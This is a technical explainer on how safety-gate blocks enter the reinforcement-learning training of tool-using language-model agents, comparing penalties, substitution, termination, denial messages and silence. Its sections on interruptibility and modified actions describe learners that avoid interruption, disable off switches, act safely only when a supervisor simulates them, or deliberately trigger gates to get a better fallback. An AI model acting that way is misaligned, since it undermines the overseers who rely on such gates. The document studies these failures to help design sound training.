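# How blocked actions enter the training of tool-using agents: penalty, substitution, termination, error message or silence

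## What is a blocked action, and where can it enter training?

A blocked action is one that an AI agent proposed but a safety check stopped from running. The agents here are language models that work on tasks by calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files, run shell commands or book flights. Developers often put a gate between the model and its tools. A gate is any check that can stop a call before it takes effect. It can be a set of hand-written rules, a formal specification that a program evaluates, or a second language model that judges each call.

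When an agent is already in use, the main purpose of blocking a harmful call is to stop it from running. In training, the blocked call also becomes part of the record of behaviour that developers use to change the model. They can penalise the call, run something harmless in its place, end the attempt, tell the agent what happened, or tell it nothing. These choices teach the agent different things because of how the training loop turns behaviour into changes in the model.

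### The training loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model by having it try a task many times and scoring the attempts. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for an agent that answers questions using a search engine. At each turn, the model writes a thought and an action. If the action is a tool call, the environment returns an observation, which is added to the text the model sees at the next turn. If it is a finish action, the model gives its answer and the episode ends. The whole sequence is called a trajectory, or rollout. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, and the model is trained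 to raise the average of that reward.

So there is one reward for the whole rollout, given at the end. If a rollout contains forty tool calls and the gate refused one, the reward doesn't identify the refused call.

*Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of recent training methods, divides the agent's state into the text that the model can see and the outside world of files and databases that its calls can change. A call that the gate blocks leaves the outside world unchanged, but the developer decides what happens to the text.

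Training alternates between sampling rollouts and updating the model, and the update needs a standard of comparison, since a reward of 1 means little on a task where every attempt earns 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues call the predominant algorithm in recent research on agents, takes its standard from the rollouts themselves. The trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task, scores each one, and computes for rollout $i$ the advantage

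$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. A rollout that beat the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes its tokens more likely in the contexts where they appeared. A rollout below the average has a negative advantage, and the update makes its tokens less likely. If all the rollouts earned the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it pulls the model towards a fixed reference version of itself, but neither of these terms treats a blocked call differently from any other text.

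*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO with one reward at the end gives every token in a completion the same value. This is the most important fact for blocked actions, because a refused command gets the same value as the good idea that came after it and the closing summary.

GRPO can also assign credit more finely if the trainer scores individual steps. Each token can then receive the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a bad score for one step affects that step and earlier ones, but not later ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO simplified, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate an advantage for each token. Wolfe reports that the developers of the language model GLM-5.2 moved back to PPO for long tasks because their agents' histories had grown so long that the system split them into pieces. Different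 rollouts of the same task then yielded different numbers of pieces, which made them poorly suited to GRPO's group comparison. With a good critic, PPO could in principle give a blocked call a lower advantage than the sound work around it, which plain GRPO cannot do.

### Value learning, policy gradients and whose action it was

Much of the evidence about gates comes from an older branch of RL that uses pendulums, simulated cars and grid worlds, where many of the learners are value-based. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) divides RL algorithms into two broad families, policy-gradient and value-based. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO and PPO, adjust the policy's probabilities directly in response to reward. Value-based methods estimate how much future reward to expect from a state, or from taking a given action in a given state, and derive the policy from those estimates. Q-learning, the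 standard example, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$ and favours the action with the highest estimate.

This difference matters in practice for a gate. A Q-learner has a separate entry for the unsafe action, and a bad result after that action lowers the entry. GRPO with a single final reward has no entry for individual actions, so it can only make a whole rollout more or less likely.

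The source of the training data also matters. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) defines on-policy learning as learning from rollouts that the current model produced, and off-policy learning as learning from trajectories that came from elsewhere, as in supervised fine-tuning on other people's examples. Q-learning works well with off-policy data because its update uses the value of the best available action, $\max_a Q(s,a)$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that this quantity estimates the value of the greedy policy however the data was collected. Policy-gradient methods typically need a correction called importance sampling, which weights each step by the probability the current policy gives the action, divided by the probability the data-collecting policy gave it.

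The distinction between proposed and executed actions matters whenever a gate runs something other than what the model chose. If the training records contain the executed action, a learner that assumes on-policy data will treat the gate's choice as the policy's.

### Gates before and after the choice

Not every gate produces blocked actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought gates into RL under the name "shields" and described two positions for one. A preemptive shield computes the list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks from that list, so there is no unsafe choice to block. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has picked and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

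Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the preemptive kind action masking. When the actions are discrete, masking sets the probability of every action that has not passed the safety check to zero and rescales the rest so that they again sum to one. The agent then never proposes an unsafe action, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, and there is no refusal to account for. Krasowski and colleagues split the post-posed kind by what runs instead. Action replacement runs some safe action, either a random one or the output of a fallback controller, which may have little to do with what the agent wanted. Action projection runs the safe action closest to the original, which requires some measure of distance between actions. (It is hard to say what the closest safe neighbour of a shell command would be.)

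Masking is attractive but awkward for language models, because they write an action token by token. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds gates in both positions for agents that must follow procedural manuals, such as a company's rules for booking travel. The gates steer agents at work and are not used to train them, but their design shows why masking is difficult. A token shield sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to forbidden tool names. Two tools called "book_flight" and "book_train" start the same way, so the shield must let the shared beginning through as long as either tool is allowed. Arguments are harder to mask because they can be arbitrary strings. The shield also constrains each argument separately, so a forbidden combination of individually acceptable values can get past it. *MENTOR* therefore checks the finished call as well. The token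 shield also needs access to the model's next-token probabilities and a new implementation for each model's tool-call format.

Their other gate, the prompt shield, checks the call once it is complete. If the call breaks a rule, it does not run, and the agent reads the rule and a suggested call that would comply. For instance, an agent that tries to book a train before checking the distance reads that it must check the distance first.

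A coding agent with a shell can write almost any command, and nobody can list the safe ones in advance. It is therefore hard to avoid checking commands after the agent has chosen them, and this kind of check produces refused actions that the training system has to handle.

### Four places where a block can leave a trace

The first place a blocked action can enter training is the record of the action. In classical RL, the learner updates from a tuple of state, action, next state and reward. Krasowski and colleagues note that after an intervention, the trainer can record either the action the policy proposed or the one that was executed. In both cases, the next state and the environment's reward are those that followed from the executed action. Recording the executed action makes the tuple match the transition that took place, but it updates the policy on an action it did not choose. They expect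 this to suit off-policy learners better than on-policy ones, and expect on-policy learners to benefit from keeping the proposed action.

A language-model agent trains on a transcript instead of a tuple, and the rules for it are stricter. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to building such training loops, says that the gradient should fall on exactly the tokens the model sampled. According to the guide, when an agent shortens or summarizes its own history partway through a task, the model continues from a history it never generated, and the usual objective is no longer well defined. The guide recommends treating everything up to the edit as a fixed prompt, with no gradient, and training only on what follows. A developer who silently replaced a blocked command in the transcript with a safe one would seem to face the same problem.

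A block can also appear in the observation, the text returned after the call. This text might be a refusal with a reason, a bare error, the result of some other command, or an empty line. Chen and colleagues exclude these tokens from the loss, the quantity whose gradient changes the model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents for safe tool use, does the same, so gradients apply only to what the model wrote: its plans, safety checks, tool calls, refusals and final answers. A denial message therefore affects training indirectly, by changing the context in which the model picks its next move, which does count in the loss. The model is not trained to write the denial message itself.

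A block can also affect the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues ask what reward the learner should assign to the action the agent picked if the shield ran a different one. They discuss two answers, a punishment for the unsafe choice or the ordinary reward that the safe action earned. With language-model agents, a block may lower the reward even if no one intended it to. If the forbidden command was the only route the agent could find to a solution, the task fails and the outcome reward is zero.

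The last place a blocked action can enter training is the loss. The trainer already has a mask that keeps tool output out of the gradient, and developers can easily extend it. They can leave out the tokens of the blocked call and keep the rest of the rollout (loss masking), or drop the entire rollout from the update (rollout filtering).

### Five responses

The responses that developers can choose from differ in which of these places they touch.

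| Response | Action on record | Observation | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Proposed action | Left open; the developer must still pick one | Loses a set amount | No change |
| Substitution: a safe action runs instead | Proposed or executed action | Result of the safe action | Whatever the safe action leads to | No change if the proposed action stays on record |
| Termination: the episode ends at the block | Proposed action | None | Whatever an unfinished task earns | Covers only the tokens up to the block |
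| Denial message | Proposed action | Text reporting the refusal, sometimes with the reason | No change | Includes the call, excludes the message |
| Silent no-op: nothing happens and nobody explains why | Proposed action | Empty or uninformative | No change | No change |

Real systems mix these forms. A trainer who subtracts reward must also either end the episode or give the agent something to read, such as a denial message. ToRL, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems by writing code, is a close precedent, though its failures were ordinary programming errors and involved no gate. According to Wolfe, ToRL returned the last line of the error message to the model when code failed, and also tested a reward of −0.5 for code that would not execute. The word "dropping" can mean either the silent no-op, where the agent receives nothing useful, or masking and filtering, where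 the learner receives nothing.

### An example with four rollouts

In this invented example, a coding agent has to make a failing test suite pass. It may install packages, but the gate blocks installs from sources the company has not approved. The trainer samples four rollouts of the task and gives each a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they do not. A block itself does not change the reward, and all of the agent's tokens count in the loss.

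| Rollout | What the gate did | Tests at the end | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| B | Blocked one install | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| C | Blocked one install | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| D | Nothing | Fail | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator would give ±0.87. The signs are the same.)

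In rollout B, the agent tried to install a package from an unapproved address. The gate blocked it, and the agent then found that a library already in the project would do the job. GRPO does not distinguish the forbidden install from the good move that followed, so the update makes both more likely, along with everything else in B. In rollout C, the update makes a similar install less likely, but only because C failed, so the gate did not affect the sign of either update.

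The pushes on B and C roughly cancel if the two calls and their contexts are alike. Value estimates learned from the same four rollouts would also give no reason to prefer attempts with or without a forbidden install, because both kinds earned 0.5 on average.

The balance depends on how well the agent recovers. If C had also found a way around its missing package and passed, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. A, B and C would each get an advantage of about +0.58, and D would get about −1.73. The update would then make both forbidden installs more likely and discourage only D, a rollout in which the agent never triggered the gate.

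## What does the agent learn when a safe action is substituted?

Suppose the agent in the coding example proposes to install a package from an unapproved address, and the gate installs an approved package instead. The tests pass and the rollout earns a reward of 1. The reward came from an action the agent didn't choose, so the trainer has to specify whether to credit that action or the one the agent proposed.

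### Four ways to record a substitution

Krasowski and colleagues list four records that a trainer can give the learner. In their notation, $s$ is the state, $a$ is the proposed action, $a^{\varphi}$ is the executed action, $s'$ is the next state and $r(s, a^{\varphi})$ is the reward the environment returns for the executed action.

| Name | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Naive | $(s,\ a,\ s',\ r(s, a^{\varphi}))$ |
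| Adaption penalty | $(s,\ a,\ s',\ r(s, a^{\varphi}) + r_{\text{penalty}}(s, a, a^{\varphi}))$ |
| Safe action | $(s,\ a^{\varphi},\ s',\ r(s, a^{\varphi}))$ |
| Both | The adaption penalty record and the safe action record, as two updates from one step |

The penalty term is negative and applies only when the agent proposes an unsafe action. If the gate runs the closest safe action instead, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed action and the safe one, so that a slightly unsafe proposal is penalized less than a very unsafe one.

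The name "naive" is a little unfair, because the naive record is accurate if the gate counts as part of the environment. It pairs the action $a$ that the agent proposed in state $s$ with what followed, so a learner trained on it finds out what its proposals lead to while the gate is there. The safe action record instead pairs what followed with $a^{\varphi}$, the action that ran. It accurately describes the environment without the gate, and a learner trained on it finds out what actions do when they run. Most disagreements about substitution are about which of these two things the learner should know.

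Practice is divided. In Krasowski and colleagues' survey of general-purpose methods that replace or project actions, six use the adaption penalty record, five the naive one and two the safe action one. (In their own experiments the penalty record did best on average.)

The choice of fallback also affects which actions appear in the training data. If a fixed controller supplies every substitute, its action appears far more often than the policy would choose it. If the gate draws a random safe action, all the safe actions appear more often, by equal amounts. Either way, the executed actions no longer follow the policy's distribution, which violates an assumption of on-policy methods.

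### Two update rules, and why the gate has to stay

Alshiekh and colleagues give their learner the executed action and its reward, so that action always gets an ordinary update. The proposed action can get either a penalty or the same reward as the executed action.

The punishment, a reward $r' < 0$, differs slightly from the adaption penalty. If the fallback earns 5 and the penalty is 1, the proposal gets a reward of 4 with the adaption penalty, which is still good, but −1 under the rule from Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent can learn that the proposal is unsafe without running it. However, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions. In a large environment, for example, the agent is punished only in the states where it proposed something unsafe, and it may meet other states later.

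If an unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, an optimal policy may well propose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because the gate always replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so the agent never has to learn to avoid them.

So the gate has to stay on after training under both rules. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals without ruling them out. The shared reward gives the agent no reason to stop making them, and if a developer removes the gate, the agent will carry out any unsafe actions it has learned to propose.

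Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The gate runs the first safe one, or picks another action if none on the list is safe. An agent that submits three unsafe actions can make four updates from a single step, one for each proposal and one for the action that ran.

The argument that learning still converges treats the gate and the environment together as one larger environment. This works only if the gate picks its substitutes by a rule that does not change over time, though the rule may be random and may depend on the current state and on what the agent proposed. If a developer used a language model to write substitutes and upgraded that model halfway through training, the condition would fail. In general, the learner must also be able to see the gate's own state. If a gate allows three installs per task, for example, the agent needs some way to know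 how many it has used.

### A worked example with one decision

Take a task with a single decision. The agent can choose Safe, which earns 5, or Unsafe, which the gate always replaces with Safe. The learner keeps a table with one entry per action, and after each attempt it moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

With the naive record, proposing Unsafe earns 5 because Safe runs instead. If the entry for Unsafe starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it rises to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, approaching 5. The entry for Safe also approaches 5. The agent is then indifferent between the two, and which one it proposes depends on how the software breaks ties.

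If each block adds a penalty of 0.1, the entry for Unsafe converges to 4.9 and the agent prefers Safe. Any penalty above zero is enough in an exact table, but in practice the estimates are noisy and could obscure a tiny penalty.

If the record contains the safe action instead, Unsafe never appears in it, because Unsafe never runs. The entry for Unsafe therefore keeps the starting value the programmer chose. If that value was 0, the agent soon settles on Safe. If it was 10 (high starting values are a common way to encourage exploration), the agent proposes Unsafe forever, because the gate replaces it each time and the entry for Safe converges to only 5. A neural network has no fixed starting entries, but it has a similar problem, since its value for an action that never ran is a guess based on other actions.

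Now suppose that the fallback is better than anything the agent can do by itself. Engineers have written a controller that earns 6, and the agent's own best safe action earns 5. With the naive record, the entry for Unsafe converges to 6. The agent does best by proposing the forbidden action every time, because that is how it gets the controller to take over. With a penalty of size $p$ the entry converges to $6 - p$, so the agent stops only if

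$$6 - p < 5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1$$

A penalty of exactly 1 produces a tie. In a longer task, the penalty must likewise exceed the advantage of having the action replaced, but that advantage is measured in long-run value instead of a single reward. Because the advantage varies by state, a fixed penalty must exceed its largest value.

| Record | Value of Unsafe when the fallback is Safe (5) | Value of Unsafe when the fallback earns 6 |
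|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5, a tie | 6, so the agent triggers the gate |
| Adaption penalty of size $p$ | $5 - p$ | $6 - p$ |
| Safe action | Stays at its starting value | Stays at its starting value |
| Both | $5 - p$ | $6 - p$ |

The last two rows don't show whether the agent can take the controller's action itself. If it can, it learns from the safe action record or the "both" record that this action is worth 6. The agent can then choose it directly, and a small penalty is enough again. The better fallback causes a lasting problem only if the agent cannot perform it or never finds out what it was.

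*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. When the shield blocks the Q-learner's choice, the system runs the allowed action to which the learner assigns the highest value. By the learner's own estimates, triggering the shield is therefore no better than choosing that action directly.

### Interruption and the agents that learn to avoid it

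In the worked example, the learner sees the consequences of its proposals. A separate line of theory covers what happens when the learner sees only the action that ran, including whether it then changes its behaviour because of the interventions.

The question first arose with human operators who press a stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it has an incentive to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change the task.

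Their remedy starts with how to represent the interruption. They treat it as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in the environment. At each step an interruption function $I$ indicates whether to interrupt, a probability $\theta_t$ limits how often this happens, and during an interruption the agent follows a separate policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$. The agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

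$$\theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1 - \theta_t I)\,\pi$$

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, despite such interruptions during learning. An agent that is always interrupted in some situation cannot explore that situation, so they keep $\theta_t$ below 1 at first and let it rise towards 1 over time.

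They use a small example to show how an agent can fail this test. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. The other gives a reward of 1 but leads to a second state, where an interruption can force a move that gives no reward. The agent discounts rewards by half at each later step. Without interruptions, the second option is worth 2 and the first is worth 1.8. Once the probability of interruption reaches one half, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account learns to avoid the state where people interrupt it and always chooses the 0.9.

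Q-learning passes the test. Because its update uses the best next action, a forced move does not lower the value of the state before it. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, fails. Sarsa updates towards the value of the next action that really happens:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $a'$ is the next action. If an interruption forces a bad $a'$, the loss flows back to the action that led there. The repair is a single change: draw $a'$ from the agent's own policy, even when something else ran. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it passes. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be repaired as easily.

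### Which algorithms ignore the gate, and which adapt to it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this from interruptions to any change in the agent's actions. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual description of an RL task. This function gives the probability that action $a$ runs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. It equals $\pi(a \mid s)$ when there is no gate, but a gate can make the two differ in any way, and $P_A$ can even depend on what the policy would do in other states.

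A learner might work against changes to its actions in two ways. It can steer towards states where the changes restrict it less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from oversight. It can also change its immediate behaviour to avoid triggering the intervention, for example by making its policy look harmless to an inspector.

To compare how different learners behave, they built a task with deliberate loopholes in its reward. The agent first chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. The reward for completing the job honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the loophole raises it to 1 and 3 respectively. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor first simulates what it would do in the simulated job. If the agent would exploit the loophole there, the supervisor replaces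 its real action with an abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

Langlois and Everitt trained four learners on this task, 100 times each, and each learner reached the same policy in all of its runs. They also tested the learners on two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch, and in the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The average rewards in this table follow from the payoffs.

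| Learner | Job it chose | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | Yes | No |

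An agent that chose reality and always completed the job honestly would average 1.8.

Q-learning repeatedly triggers the abort because its learning rule here updates the value of the executed action. The loss of 3 is therefore assigned to "abort", even when the agent proposed "exploit". The value of "exploit" stays at 3, the points it earned when it did run, so the agent never learns that proposing it can lead to the abort. Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning converges under these conditions, it converges to the best policy for an environment with no gate.

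Virtual Sarsa is their version of Orseau and Armstrong's repaired Sarsa, and it behaves the same way. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually ran, so it takes the abort into account when choosing between the two jobs and picks the simulation. In reality, it still tries to exploit, because it ignores the gate when comparing immediate actions. Evolution strategies, a simple form of policy search, try variations of a whole policy and keep those with higher total reward. They adapt completely, which here means they behave well in the simulation and exploit in reality.

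In these results, whether a learner adapts to interventions depends on whether the quantity it estimates includes them. Leike and colleagues had suspected from earlier experiments that off-policy learners ignore interventions and on-policy learners adapt, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them too.

Whether ignoring the gate is good depends on the purpose. It is the right behaviour for a stop button, since nobody wants an agent that avoids its operators. Langlois and Everitt also consider Q-learning arguably preferable in their loophole task despite its poor reward, because it exploits the loophole openly, which reveals that the reward is wrong. But ignoring the gate doesn't help a developer who hopes training will make forbidden commands rarer, because the learner has no reason to stop proposing a profitable forbidden action. The whisky result shows that the same behaviour can also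 hurt the agent.

Their proof also requires every action to run in every state infinitely often, a condition that real gates tend to violate. Langlois and Everitt point out that ordinary random exploration cannot ensure this when something else changes the actions. A strict gate never runs the forbidden command, so the learner never gets evidence to update the entry for that command, as in the worked example.

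Langlois and Everitt also note that if the experimenter records the action before it is changed, the drunken moves become part of how the environment works, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. In the terms of Krasowski and colleagues, Q-learning ignores the gate with the safe action record and adapts to it with the naive record. Langlois and Everitt add that recording the original action has this effect only when the change depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state, so it would not work for their supervisor, who looks at what the policy does in other states.

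### Policy gradients, and what the critic should learn from

Neither paper tested the policy-gradient methods that developers use for language models, but a short derivation shows where these belong. Let $g(a^{\varphi} \mid s, a)$ be the probability that the gate runs $a^{\varphi}$ when the agent proposes $a$. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of a whole rollout is

$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; g(a^{\varphi}_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^{\varphi}_t)$$

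Only the first factor depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. When the trainer takes the logarithm and differentiates, the gate and the environment drop out, and the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the naive record, which pairs the proposed actions with the reward that the executed actions earned. A policy-gradient learner that records the proposed action therefore improves the reward it earns with the gate in place. By this argument, it is one of the learners that adapt, and it is open to the better-fallback problem. If the gate inspects the policy itself, as the supervisor in the loophole task did, $g$ also depends on $\theta$, and this formula omits part of the effect.

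The formula gives the right direction on average, but that doesn't guarantee smooth training. Krasowski and colleagues report that Gros and colleagues (2020) studied gates that project an unsafe action to the closest safe one. Q-learning needed no change with the naive record, but for policy-gradient methods they argued that learning is stable only if the gradient includes the projection.

PPO trains its critic alongside the policy, which in this pairing is called the actor. When a critic estimates the value of individual actions, as a Q-function does, there is a good argument for training it on the executed action, because that action produced the next state and the reward. Recording the proposed action instead would teach the critic that a forbidden command leads to the good results of a safe one, and its estimates would be wrong once the gate was removed.

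However, the actor's update depends on the value of its own proposal, and a critic trained only on executed actions has to extrapolate that value when the proposal was blocked. The "both" record fixes this by adding a penalised entry for the proposal. A critic of this type works well off-policy, so it can learn from actions from either source.

The on-policy objection is more serious for PPO and GRPO. The choice between the proposed and the executed action matters mainly in the term $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, since PPO's usual critic estimates the value of a state and takes no action as input. That term requires the action the policy sampled. If the trainer uses the executed action instead, the result is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. The rule is therefore reasonable for a Q-function, as long as the blocked proposals are recorded elsewhere, but the policy update in PPO or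 GRPO should use the proposed action.

### Substituted commands in a language model's transcript

None of the works above trained a language model, so the following argument rests on the mathematics of the update. In a transcript, the record of the action is the text of the command. A trainer that uses the safe action record would replace the command the model wrote with the gate's command and train on the edited transcript.

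The model did not sample the tokens of the substituted command, but when the rollout has a positive advantage, the update raises their probability. This amounts to supervised learning on text the model didn't write, weighted by how the task turned out. The developer may want this.

When the advantage is negative, substitution can make the forbidden command more likely. Suppose the model gives a forbidden command a probability of 0.90, another command 0.09 and the gate's safe command 0.01. The model proposes the forbidden command, the gate substitutes the safe one, and the task later fails for an unrelated reason. With an advantage of −1, the update changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The safe command therefore becomes less likely and the forbidden one more likely.

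Importance sampling only partly corrects for substitution. Suppose the model would choose the forbidden command with probability 0.90 and the safe one with probability 0.01. If the gate always replaces the forbidden command with the safe one, the safe command runs with probability 0.91. Importance sampling multiplies that command's contribution by 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, so the substituted step hardly counts. This removes most of the perverse effect, but also most of what the agent could learn from the step. Importance sampling also cannot supply the missing information about the forbidden command, because it requires every action the model might choose to have some chance of running, and the gate never lets that command run.

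PPO-style trainers compare the model's current probability for each token with its probability when the rollout was collected. If the software computes the second probability by scoring the edited transcript with the old model, the ratio of the two starts at 1 for the inserted tokens, just as it does for tokens the model wrote. The trainer then applies no correction for the substitution and raises no error.

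The trainer could instead leave the proposed command in place and return the output of the substitute. This corresponds to the naive record, and the gradient falls on the tokens the model generated. But the transcript is now wrong about what happened, because it shows a command to delete a directory followed by a list of the files in it. The model may retry the deletion as if it had failed, or act as if the command does something it doesn't do. The update then reinforces or discourages decisions based on this false transcript.

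*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model from Langlois and Everitt so that each decision can depend on the current state but not on whether a human is about to override it. A language-model agent is in the same position when it writes a command, but at the next turn it can take the override into account if the transcript shows it.

So a trainer can keep the proposed command as the model wrote it and record in the observation that the gate blocked it, which command the gate ran instead, and what the output was. Every token in the loss then comes from the policy, and the history is accurate. Because the agent can see the fallback, in the example with the better fallback it could learn to issue the 6-point action itself, if its tools allow it, and the advantage of triggering the gate would disappear.

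If the developer also wants the model to imitate the gate's commands, a separate supervised loss is cleaner. The developer can pair the original context with the safe command and give the example a fixed positive weight, so that an unrelated failure later in the task cannot train the model away from that command. If a pipeline has to insert the substitute into the agent's own turn, masking at least keeps the inserted tokens out of the gradient. Hugging Face's guide recommends a similar treatment for edited histories.

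## What does the agent learn when a blocked action costs it reward?

The adaption penalty subtracts reward after the gate has run a different action in place of the blocked one. A trainer can also run nothing and subtract an amount $p$ for the block. In GRPO, the effect of that subtraction depends on how large $p$ is compared with the other reward differences within the group.

### The penalty in the four-rollout example

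In the earlier example, a coding agent earned 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed, and the gate blocked one install in rollout B and one in rollout C. With a penalty of $p$ per block, the rewards for A, B, C and D are $1$, $1-p$, $-p$ and $0$. Their mean is $(1-p)/2$ and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+p^2}/2$, so the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_A = \frac{1+p}{\sqrt{1+p^2}}, \quad \hat{A}_B = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{1+p^2}}, \quad \hat{A}_C = -\hat{A}_A, \quad \hat{A}_D = -\hat{A}_B$$

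| Rollout | Block? | Tests | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Pass | +1 | +1.34 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| B | Yes | Pass | +1 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| C | Yes | Fail | −1 | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| D | No | Fail | −1 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |

With a penalty of 0.5, B's reward is still above average, so the update makes its forbidden install more likely. But C also contains a forbidden install, and the update pushes C down three times as hard as it pushes B up. If the two calls and their contexts are alike, the net push on the install is about −0.89. Without a penalty the two pushes cancelled, so here any $p$ above zero makes the net push negative.

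With a penalty of 2, B's reward falls below the average and D's ends up above it. The agent in D never triggered the gate, but it never fixed the tests either. It may have edited the wrong file, or read the error and stopped. The update makes whatever it did more likely, so a large flat penalty can reinforce giving up.

The penalty also weakens the signal from the task. The advantages of the two passing rollouts add up to $2/\sqrt{1+p^2}$, which is 1.79 at $p=0.5$ and 0.89 at $p=2$. A harsher penalty increases the standard deviation used to normalize the advantages, so less of the update reinforces passing the tests.

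How large does $p$ have to be? If attempts with a forbidden call succeed with probability $q_1$ and attempts without one succeed with probability $q_0$, the agent does better without the call once $p > q_1 - q_0$. A blocked call does nothing, so $q_1$ should rarely be much higher than $q_0$ unless the gate supplies a useful substitute. A small penalty is therefore usually enough on average. (Penalties per block also add up. At 0.3 each, four blocks cost 1.2, and an agent that kept trying and finally passed ranks below one that gave up.)

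On hard tasks, though, even a small penalty can reinforce giving up. Suppose all four rollouts fail and the gate blocked a call in one of them. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and $-p$, and the advantages are +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, whatever the size of $p$. After normalization, even a penalty of 0.01 produces a full-sized update that reinforces three failures. If all four rollouts pass, the advantages are the same, but the update reinforces three successes without a blocked call, as the developer wanted.

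### Charging the whole attempt or only the call

So far, the penalty has been part of the rollout's single reward, so it affects every token. At $p=2$, the update discourages B's forbidden install and, just as strongly, the tokens in which the agent discovers that a library already in the project would work.

A trainer can instead compute the advantages from the test results alone, then subtract $p$ only from the advantages of the tokens in the blocked call. With $p=2$, the two schemes compare as follows.

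| Rollout | Penalty on the rollout: every token | Penalty on the call: the forbidden install | Penalty on the call: everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | None | +1 |
| B | −0.45 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1.34 | −3 | −1 |
| D | +0.45 | None | −1 |

The recovery in B now keeps its full credit, and D stays at −1 however large the penalty is. If all four rollouts fail, the task advantages are zero and the update changes only the blocked call. Call-level penalties therefore don't reward giving up, at least not directly.

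They have their own weaknesses. If the agent wrote in its thoughts that it would fetch the package from an unapproved server, the command follows almost automatically, and penalizing only the command leaves the plan at +1 in B. The step-level version of GRPO described earlier deals with this because a bad score for one step also counts against the steps before it, but those steps include the sound work done before the block. A forbidden install also shares most of its tokens with a permitted one, so the penalty may make the agent somewhat less willing to install anything until successful installs in other rollouts correct this.

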